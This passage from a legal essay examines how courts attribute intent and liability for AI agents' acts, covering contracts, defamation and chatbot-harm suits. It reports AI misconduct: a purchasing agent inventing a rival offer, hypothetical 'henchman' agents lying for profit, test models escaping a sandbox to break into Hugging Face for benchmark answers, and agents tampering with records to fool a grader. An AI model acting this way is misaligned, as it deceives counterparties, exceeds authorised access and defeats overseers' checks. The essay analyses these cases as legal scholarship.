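In the original example, however, no human had seen the email. The missing fact was only in the agent's records, so a court would have to count the agent as an employee to include it. Even when all the employees are human, adding up what they know does not automatically establish a guilty intention. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims, because this would amount to a loose form of constructive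 knowledge.

### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with people who use an unwitting person to carry out a crime. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave poison to the child's nurse and said it was medicine. The nurse did not use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. The court treated the mother as if she had given the baby the poison herself, and she was guilty of murder.

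The rule transfers the boy's act to the mother but not a state of mind, because she already intended to kill. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for someone who causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the act. An AI agent is not a person, but a court would be unlikely to acquit a fraudster because he used software instead of a child.

This rule fits the consultancy well in the version of the case where it fine-tuned the purchasing agent on dishonest negotiations and wanted suppliers to be deceived. It does not fit the employee who asked the agent to cut costs, because he wanted only a lower price.

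A claimant who relies on this rule doesn't need to ascribe an intention to the agent, and doing so may weaken the claim. If the agent itself intended the fraud, it is no longer an innocent intermediary. If the agent were human, a prosecutor would then accuse the person behind the scheme of helping or encouraging the agent's crime. But with software there would be no other criminal to help or encourage, so the missing wrongdoer would again be a problem.

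### Careless selection and supervision

An employer is also liable for its own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising its staff. A haulage firm that hires a lorry driver without checking his licence is at fault before he drives. A company can be careless with an AI agent in the same ways, for instance by choosing one it has not tested or letting it send emails that nobody reviews.

A company sued for its own carelessness is not answering for the agent's wrong, so the agent's legal status hardly matters. Some American courts, however, hold an employer liable for poor supervision only if the employee committed a wrong. A person harmed by an AI agent could avoid that requirement by suing the company for careless use of a tool.

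Gervais and Nay suggest that a company that declines to run available stress tests on an agent in a high-risk setting might be wilfully blind, and so be treated as knowing rather than careless. But wilful blindness requires awareness of a high probability, and a manager who has heard that the agent invents an offer in one email out of 50 is aware of only a 2 per cent chance that any particular email is false. That may be enough for recklessness, but it is much less than knowledge that the supplier is being deceived.

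### Attribution without legal status

Gervais and Nay do not think the missing wrongdoer is a serious obstacle, because they treat attribution as separate from legal status. On their view, *respondeat superior* already extends to AI. The instructions given to the agent define the scope of its employment, so the principal is liable for more of what the agent does when the instructions are broad.

In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a US appeals court treated the recommendations made by TikTok's algorithm as the platform's own expressive conduct, without needing to treat the algorithm as a person. Statutes that recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" likewise bind people to transactions that no human reviewed.

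These examples show that the law can attribute software's acts to a company, but none of them attributes a guilty state of mind from software to the company. *TikTok* concerned who was responsible for the recommendations, and the contract statutes concern whether there is a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's highest court looked to the programmer's knowledge to determine the state of mind behind a program's trades. Gervais and Nay's comparison with companies has the same limit, because the law does not recognise an AI agent, unlike an employee, as having a state of mind that could be attributed to a company.

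A court could still extend the existing rules by analogy, as the Supreme Court did for the railway in 1909. But it would be making new law, and the Taskforce's statement suggests that English judges may be reluctant to do so.

### Giving agents duties but no rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties even if they have no rights and are not legal persons. An agent's breach of such a duty could supply the missing wrong. They propose this because capable agents can read laws, reason about them and try to comply. The proposal is mainly about agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and they consider the case strongest in government, where officials' immunities often leave victims without a remedy.

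The Taskforce takes the opposite view of current law, holding that AI cannot owe duties or incur liability in its own right, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* notes that the Law Commission had raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a discussion paper. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would stop well short of that.

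If the purchasing agent had a legal duty not to deceive, its email could breach that duty. The manufacturer might then be liable, as Mrs Schubert's husband's employer was, even though nobody could sue the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues do not rely on this argument. They present their proposal as a complement to making principals liable, and want agents designed to refuse illegal instructions.

They think liability alone may not be enough because of what they call "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when doing so serves their principal. Suppose a henchman expects a lie to save the manufacturer 40,000 dollars, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier will find out and recover that amount. The expected cost is only 4,000 dollars, so the henchman lies. The lie would be unprofitable only if the damages exceeded 400,000 dollars. An agent designed to follow the law would not make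 this calculation.

One objection to placing a legal duty on an agent is that the duty means little if nobody can enforce it against the agent. A legislature could instead require companies to ensure that their agents do not deceive anyone, and victims would receive the same compensation. Placing the duty on the agent would have the practical advantage of letting courts apply existing law on human conduct, without a separate statute for each kind of wrong. Courts would still need to establish the agent's state of mind, and they would need a rule making someone liable for what the agent did.

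### Software as part of the corporate mind

Mihailis Diamantis, who also proposed the combined human and AI standard for negligence, avoids the problem of the missing wrongdoer in another way. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he argues that algorithms can be part of a company's mind, drawing on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a notebook can be part of a person's mind in much the same sense. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember and consults his notebook as other people consult their memories.

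On this view the manufacturer itself makes the false statement, and it gets some of its knowledge and purposes from the purchasing agent, just as it does from its staff. The manufacturer is a legal person and already has a duty not to deceive, so its liability does not depend on the agent committing a wrong.

The idea needs a limit, or a company might be held to intend everything done by any software it uses. Diamantis suggests one in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021). He would treat an algorithm's acts as a company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. The manufacturer clearly benefits from the discount. Its control is less complete, since it can switch the agent off and set its goal but cannot retrain the model.

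American courts can convict a company for an employee's crime even if the employee disobeyed company policy, provided that he was acting within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This weakens the objection the manufacturer might raise, that it would never have approved the lie, whereas Otto trusts his notebook.

A harder problem is that the theory applies to companies but not to people. Suppose a self-employed trader uses the same purchasing agent and it sends the same email. He has a mind of his own and never thought of a rival offer, and most courts would find it very strange to say that he intended the lie because his software did. The supplier would therefore win only if the buyer was incorporated.

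At the other extreme, a company might have no human staff. Gervais and Nay point out that AI systems can lawfully operate limited liability companies under the law of several US states. A court applying the rule from *New York Central* would find no employee whose knowledge it could attribute to such a company. Diamantis's approach could let the court treat the company as having a mind, but a victim would gain little if the owners had left it with no money.

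### Whose agent is it?

Any rule that charges the agent's conduct to its principal also has to identify the principal. In the purchasing agent's case, the three companies had different kinds of control and received different benefits. The manufacturer set the goal, let the agent write in its name and kept the 40,000 dollars. The deployer wrote the standing instructions, chose which tools the agent could use and could have installed a check on the agent's emails. It received a subscription fee. The developer shaped how readily the model would lie, and may have earned a few cents from the negotiation.

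*Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith*, an English case from the 1940s, involved a similar division of control. A harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver carelessly injured a man. Although the contract made the driver the firm's employee for the job, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the firm could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane.

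The manufacturer likewise told the agent what to achieve, while the deployer had more control over how it worked. If the agent accidentally deleted the supplier's files, the crane case would suggest holding the deployer responsible. A false statement is different because the recipient relied on the name attached to it. Gervais and Nay stress the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal is bound if its own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that an agent acts for it. The supplier had good reason to think that the manufacturer was making the claim about the rival offer.

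The manufacturer is therefore the most natural principal for the email, though a court need not choose only one. English courts have held two employers vicariously liable for the same worker when both had the right to control how he did the job.

The answer is less clear if the employee had started using the agent without permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that most organisations now have AI agents they never approved, often without their directors' knowledge. The manufacturer could argue it had delegated nothing to the software. But it had delegated purchasing to the employee, and the supplier could not have known from an email sent from the company's address that the agent was unauthorised.

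### Why the developer is hardest to reach

The developer probably knows more than anyone else about whether its model tends to lie, and it could correct the problem for every customer at once. But the developer is usually not the principal. The purchasing agent did not write in the developer's name or bargain on its behalf. The connection is even weaker when, as is common, the developer licenses a general-purpose model and the deployer builds the agent around it.

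A negligence claim faces difficulties too. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a narrow application may owe a duty of care to the people its errors could harm. It thinks the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, is unlikely to owe one if the harm comes from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. A&O Shearman explain that such a model has so many possible uses that a victim may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable.

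Contracts can protect the developer further. Suppose the supplier recovers 40,000 dollars from the deployer, and a court considers the developer 70 per cent responsible. The developer's fair share would be 28,000 dollars. But if its contract with the deployer limits all claims to the 1,000 dollars the deployer has paid in fees, the deployer bears the other 39,000. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass liability on to their customers or back to their AI suppliers.

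A deployer in England can ask a court to make another wrongdoer contribute to the compensation under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if that wrongdoer is also liable for the victim's damage. If the developer owed the victim no duty, the deployer has no claim under the Act and must rely on its contract with the developer.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's analysis that a developer is more likely to be liable for an AI system that can do more without human input. The Taskforce compares a criminal's deliberate misuse of AI to misuse of a kitchen knife, for which the maker is not generally liable. This comparison does not help a developer whose model lies without anyone asking it to.

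A claimant can also base a claim on the developer's own conduct. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after the company's agents and models were allegedly involved in several cyberattacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Because this allegation concerns the company's own knowledge, California does not need to charge OpenAI with an AI agent's intention.

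### California's AB 316

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified, deployed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies.

In a negligence case, if the supplier shows that the deployer carelessly omitted a check on the agent's claims, then under the statute the deployer cannot argue that the agent's own choice to lie was the real cause. The result is close to the Taskforce's comparison with a child.

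But a defence is different from an element of the claim. To prove deceit, the supplier still has to show that a defendant had the required state of mind. When the manufacturer replies that none of its staff had heard of the email, it is pointing out that the supplier has not shown this, which it can do without claiming that the agent acted autonomously. Similarly, a law that stopped dog owners from arguing that "the dog did it by itself" would help a bitten postman, but would not prove that the owner had set the dog on him.

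A claimant might argue for a broader reading of AB 316, on the ground that a defendant who says "nobody here meant it" is in effect saying that the AI acted alone. The wording makes this difficult, because the statute concerns what caused the harm, not what anyone intended. The legislature could have supplied the intent in civil cases by providing that a state of mind ascribed to an AI agent also belongs to the party for which the agent acts, but AB 316 contains no such rule.

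## Civil law: contracts, falsehoods and harmful conversations

AB 316 does not change the requirements of any civil claim, so what a plaintiff must prove about anyone's state of mind depends on the claim. Contract law is the easiest to apply to AI agents, because courts have long judged agreement by outward signs.

### Contracts that nobody read

Lawyers call this approach the objective theory of contract. The standard American example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man who had agreed to sell his farm claimed he was joking. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs".

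The theory has a subjective half that textbooks often leave out. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, points out that the buyer in *Lucy* also had to believe the offer was serious. A buyer who realised the seller was joking could not have enforced the sale, however serious the signed paper looked.

Statutes have extended the theory to software. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the intention that a contract needs comes from the way people program and use the machine. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, has a similar rule. If the purchasing agent orders 5,000 units on a Sunday, when nobody at the manufacturer is working, the manufacturer still has to pay for them.

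The statutes succeed in ascribing intent, but only an intention to be bound, and only to a person or company that chose to use the software. They do not address what anyone knew, which matters when one side wants to escape a contract because of a mistake or a lie.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what knowledge to ascribe to a trading program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a company, traded through a program. In April 2017 a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside market data, and most of the orders on it disappeared. The platform then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether for them at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, which it used when it detected too few other orders.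 The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at roughly the fallback price, and B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. A court can undo a contract for such a mistake if the other side knew about it, but no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

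The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 in a thin market and had not expected that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine was in breach. Lord Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have let the reversal stand because a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

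The majority's approach suits a deterministic program, which always responds to the same input in the same way and does only what its programmer told it to do. It is much harder to apply to an agent that composes its own offers. Suppose the supplier's sales software misplaces a decimal point and offers 5,000 units at 9.20 dollars each instead of 92, and the purchasing agent accepts, so the order costs 46,000 dollars instead of 460,000. The people who built the purchasing agent had never thought about this order, so on the majority's approach the supplier would probably have to deliver. On Lord Mance's approach it would not, because any buyer who knew that the usual price was about 100 dollars would have noticed the error.

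Lord Mance's test gives the better result here, because without it a company could profit from other people's obvious mistakes by letting software do its buying. The test ascribes knowledge that nobody had, but the consequences are mild, since the buyer loses a windfall and nobody calls the buyer dishonest. Using the same ascribed knowledge to make the buyer pay damages for fraud would be much harsher.

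### Toomey's zombies

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, uses machine contracts to argue that a strict version of the objective theory is false. Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for 1,000 dollars and another replies that they have a deal. An observer would see an agreement, so on the strict version the models have made a contract that the state should enforce, a result Toomey finds absurd.

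Hoffman summarises the argument in two steps. First, the models' words may not mean anything, because many philosophers think that words communicate only if someone is using them to communicate. If clouds happened to form a sentence, nobody would have said it. Second, even if the words did have a meaning, there would be no reason to enforce them, because the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, all depend on people having mental states.

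Toomey prefers to treat the objective theory as a rule of evidence. On this view, courts go by outward signs because these are the best guide to what people actually agreed, and because a seller who regrets a sale has a reason to claim he was joking. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen argues that contract law uses four objective theories, one of which is evidentiary. If Cohen is right, Toomey's example refutes only the claim that outward signs are always enough.

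Hoffman largely accepts the theory but doubts that it will decide many cases, because real agents act for people. Toomey can explain algorithmic trading as two humans agreeing in advance to accept a program's results. This explanation works less well when someone authorises an agent but not the particular transaction. Hoffman and Bridget McCormack imagine a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday the company takes the goods and pays the invoices without reading the terms.

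A principal that knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal ratifies it, including the terms it never saw. The company will say it did not know, and Hoffman expects suppliers to reply that it was wilfully blind. This brings the argument about states of mind back into contract law.

Hoffman's practical argument is stronger than Toomey's. Suppliers who ship goods rely on the deal whether or not an AI agent negotiated it, and a company could use its agents more recklessly if it could disown any contract it disliked. But Toomey is right that the intention in the statutes is a fiction that needs justifying. Protecting suppliers who relied on the deal justifies holding the company to it, but is not evidence that anyone at the company was dishonest.

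Hoffman describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's published policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The customer won his claim of negligent misrepresentation, which did not require him to prove that anyone meant to mislead him.

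### Defamation by a system with no opinions

False statements about people raise the problem of intent more directly. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", a requirement the Supreme Court introduced in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Actual malice means that the publisher, whether spiteful or not, knew the statement was false or published it with reckless disregard for the truth, that is, despite serious doubts. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence.

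Ayres and Balkin would treat a defamatory output from a language model as a sign of a possible design defect, like a fault in a car. They think it makes no sense to look for actual malice in a model, and they reject the comparison with a careless journalist because a model does not research a story before publishing it. Under their approach, developers would have to choose training data carefully, test for and filter defamatory output, and keep updating their safeguards. If one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, each would be responsible for its own part. Developers should also warn users, but a warning would not excuse careless design.

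Human users do have intentions, so Ayres and Balkin would apply ordinary defamation law to them with some additions. Someone who prompts a model for damaging material about a public figure, true or not, would count as acting with actual malice. Users would also have to take reasonable steps to check a model's claims before publishing them.

A plaintiff who treats defamation as a design problem does not have to prove what a machine was thinking, but does need evidence of what a better design would have done. That evidence can be expensive, and the plaintiff in the best-known American case produced none.

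### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious at once and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, as Goldman recounts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters sued OpenAI. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds.

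The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, had seen warnings about it, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. The reasonable person here is an unusually well-informed observer. A neighbour of Walters who rarely used AI might have believed the same output.

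Walters could not show fault either. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this would be strict liability, since a developer would then be liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and did not rebut the testimony of OpenAI's expert that its efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading". Those efforts, and OpenAI's warnings, also helped defeat his claim of actual malice. He also conceded that he had suffered no harm.

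The court's view of negligence resembles Ayres and Balkin's, because both depend on how well the developer reduced the risk. They differ on warnings, which helped OpenAI on both what its output meant and whether it was at fault. A commentary from the think tank AEI welcomes the role of warnings as an incentive for developers to be open about their products' flaws. But if warnings were always enough, a developer could write a one-sentence warning and neglect the design. Goldman adds that OpenAI will nearly always meet the industry standard because it practically sets that standard, while smaller companies may not.

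Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* describes a broader defence, that hallucinations involve no human choice and so can never amount to actual malice. This is persuasive when nobody at the company knows of the falsehood, but much weaker once the victim has written to complain.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, did complain. He sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that the statements are true. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026.

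The ruling is narrow. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and considers only whether he could possibly win. Google had also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Claims Journal (2026) notes that Adams identified several new legal issues without resolving them.

Adams explained that a public figure who sues an organisation must ultimately prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. This requirement comes from the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, so a state court could not treat it as met by ascribing malice to the software and charging that malice to Google.

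Starbuck relies partly on what the AI said about itself. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck calls the AI a habitual liar but wants the court to believe its confession. Adams answered that the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately, and that evidence gathered later could settle the question. That assumption is generous, because a system that invents crimes can also invent a confession, and a language model does not usually have access to records of how engineers designed it or what it has told other users.

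Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department are more promising. They arrived on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements, which dates from 14 August. If the responsible people learned from the letters that the AI was making these accusations and let it continue, a jury could find actual malice in the ordinary way, without ascribing a state of mind to the AI.

The letters are not yet in evidence, and their exact contents matter, because someone who reads that the AI has falsely called Starbuck a rapist can't tell from this that it will later invent a shooting. But receiving such a letter is very different from knowing only that a model gets one answer in 10,000 wrong, since Google would have known the victim's name and could have checked what its tools said about him.

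Starbuck had previously sued Meta over its AI, and they settled in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, according to The Daily Upside's *When AI Hallucinations Amount to Defamation, Who's Liable?* A private company has less to prove. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025, according to Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company will probably not need to prove actual malice to win compensation for lost business.

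### Courts that need no guilty mind

In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich ruled against Google without having to find malice. AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams. The court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. German law allows such an injunction even if the defendant was not at fault.

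The main dispute was therefore whose statements they were. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries use their own wording and contain claims found in none of the sources. It added that victims would have no legal remedy if courts treated the summaries like ordinary search results. It also rejected Google's argument that users can check the answers, whereas the Georgia court gave weight to warnings. Google planned to appeal, as So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

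English defamation law also pays little attention to what the publisher meant. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic story about the misbehaviour of a man called Artemus Jones, a name it said it had made up. A real barrister with that name sued and won, because reasonable readers would have thought the story was about him. A claimant today must show serious harm to their reputation, but does not have to prove that anyone knew the words were false.

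The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore concentrates on whether a chatbot's words count as a company's. According to SCL, the Taskforce concludes that a company may be liable for AI output that it adopted, authorised or held out as its own. The Taskforce takes the same approach to attribution in deceit. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* adds that no English court has yet decided whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person or company.

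### The supplier's claim in England

The Taskforce's analysis supports half of the supplier's claim. The manufacturer let the purchasing agent write to suppliers from the company's address and in its name, and so held the agent out as communicating for the company. An English court would therefore probably treat the email about the rival's offer as the manufacturer's statement.

The supplier would still lose a claim for deceit, because nobody at the three companies had the dishonest state of mind that the Taskforce requires. Even if the agent's records proved that it invented the offer, the result would be the same, because only the software would have had the intention.

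An English supplier has another remedy, which does not require dishonesty. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that induces a contract by a false statement must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement on reasonable grounds. Young warns in *When chatbots mislead* (2026) that the rules on misrepresentation assume human intention and agency. But here the lack of a human mind weakens the manufacturer's defence, because none of its staff had heard of the rival's offer and so none of them can have believed in it. If the court accepts that the email was the manufacturer's statement, and that the supplier would otherwise have sold at 100 dollars a unit, the supplier should recover its 40,000 dollars.

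If the agent had instead misread an old price list, the positions would be reversed. The manufacturer would then want the court to ascribe the agent's mistaken belief to the company, so that it could say it believed the offer was real. A court that refused to ascribe software's guilty mind to a company would have trouble explaining why it should ascribe an innocent one.

The supplier's case would also change if its own software had read the email and cut the price. A claimant in deceit must show that it relied on the lie. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), which discusses the Danish tax authority's failed fraud claim in *SKAT v Solo Capital*, advises companies that they must be able to prove their system was built to rely on the particular information being true. A supplier that cannot explain why its pricing software gives discounts might struggle to prove that the invented offer made any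 difference.

### Chatbots and the deaths of two teenagers

The most serious civil cases concern conversations that allegedly contributed to a user's death. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also held that the app was a product for product liability claims that concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In July 2025 she declined to certify the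 ruling for an immediate appeal.

As in *Starbuck*, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective, that it caused the death, or that a chatbot intended anything.

Gervais and Nay nevertheless present *Garcia* as a "doctrinal proof of concept" for their theory. They argue that tort law treats as intentional any deliberate design choice that predictably makes users rely on a system, at least when courts decide whether there was a duty or a defect. They are right that the ruling departs from the older view of software as information or a service, which made strict product liability largely unavailable. But a plaintiff can prove a design defect without proving anyone's intention, and the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. The ruling better supports Ayres and Balkin's view that courts should judge the design.

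Garcia's case will not test either theory further, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle it and several similar lawsuits from other families. They did not disclose the terms. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it, since it is one trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, a California case still ongoing when Mandagere described it in July 2026, raises similar questions about a general-purpose chatbot. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them. They argue that OpenAI should have built in measures to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to seek help from crisis services.

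This evidence would be very hard to interpret if a court had to ascribe an intention to ChatGPT. In some messages ChatGPT allegedly pushed Raine towards suicide, and in others it urged him to get help, so an observer could find support for opposite intentions in the same conversations. The evidence is easier to use in a claim about design. A hundred warnings suggest that OpenAI had tried to protect users like Raine, but also that its system had repeatedly detected the danger. The court can then consider whether a reasonable developer would have made the system do more than repeat its advice, for example by ending the conversation or alerting a person.

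## Criminal law: when an AI agent breaks into a computer system

In the lawsuits over chatbots, a judge can set intention aside and ask whether the company designed its product carefully, but criminal courts can rarely do this. The main hacking offences in the United States and Britain apply to a person who meant to get into a computer without permission. In July 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being told to.

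### The 2026 intrusions

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) dates the models' escape to 9 July, when the models found a flaw in the one link between their isolated test environment and the outside world. Two days later they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and carried out about 17,000 actions there. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

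OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a test that scores AI systems on turning software flaws into working attacks. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the models inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and took them from its systems. Virtualization Review (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' normal restrictions for the test. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

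OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude models had got into the live systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that had left some test environments connected to the internet.

### Whether the agents meant to get in

OpenAI's agents behaved like intruders with a purpose, getting past one barrier after another and choosing Hugging Face for what it might contain. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* concludes that they were certainly trying to get into its systems on purpose, and cites Gervais and Nay's argument that courts should look at how an agent functions. The formal definitions of intention support this conclusion. The agents would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face if they had already had the solutions, so the access was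 a means to a high score.

There is also some evidence of concealment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents took part and tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader (cited in Lopez, 2026, *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*). This suggests that they were hiding their cheating from the grader, but it is weaker evidence that they understood they had no right to be in Hugging Face's systems.

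At a Senate hearing in September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Ohm's test is a version of the reasonable observer's judgement, and it shows how purposeful the conduct was. But it also changes the fact that causes the legal difficulty, because the law can attribute an employee's state of mind to the company but not an AI agent's.

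Intent is harder to ascribe in the Anthropic cases, because Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. A model that believed this could have mistaken a real company's server for part of the exercise, which it had permission to attack. The network traffic alone would look much like the break-in at Hugging Face. But a human tester who made the same mistake would not have meant to enter anyone's system without permission, and a court that ascribed intent from conduct alone would miss that difference.

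### Who "accesses" a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. One of its broadest offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. This is a crime even if the information has no value and the intruder makes no profit.

The first element requires someone who "accesses" a computer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered who accesses the computer when an AI agent does the browsing. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose "Assistant" logs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them. A trial judge had ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

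The appeals court lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the court read "whoever" in the Act to mean a person, not a software tool. On that reading, the customer accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. The court relied on how the product works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

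The ruling does not protect developers in general. It concerned a preliminary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It also left open whether a company could be liable for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts a website directly from the company's servers.

The Hugging Face intrusion had both of these features. OpenAI set up the test, chose the task and ran the models itself, so there was no outside customer. If software cannot be the one that "accesses" a computer, OpenAI is the most plausible candidate. The reasoning that helped Perplexity could therefore hurt OpenAI on this element, though it does not settle whether OpenAI accessed Hugging Face intentionally.

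### What "intentionally" applies to

The leading case on intent under the Act also involved a program that went further than its author wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor the computers' security was, and he had tried to keep the program from slowing them down. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, and normally moved on if it did. But an administrator could block the program by making a computer always report that it had a copy, so Morris had the program copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often computers would be checked, and machines across the country crashed.

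In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction, rejecting his argument that the government had to prove he meant to cause the damage. It held that "intentionally" in the Act as it then stood applied to the access, not the damage. The conviction stood because Morris had intended his program to enter other people's computers without permission.

According to Cohen and colleagues, the car owner in the civil case *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021) complained that a remote software update from Porsche had damaged his car's system. Porsche had not meant to cause damage, but the court held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, because the company had meant to access the system.

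Cohen and colleagues think these cases support a charge against an AI company whether one blames the models or the people who switched off the safeguards. The cases do defeat one possible defence, that a program spread or caused damage without further instructions. But Morris and Porsche both intended the access, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to break into practice targets inside a closed environment and tried to keep them there. A tester who had told an agent to break into any server it could reach would be much closer to Morris.

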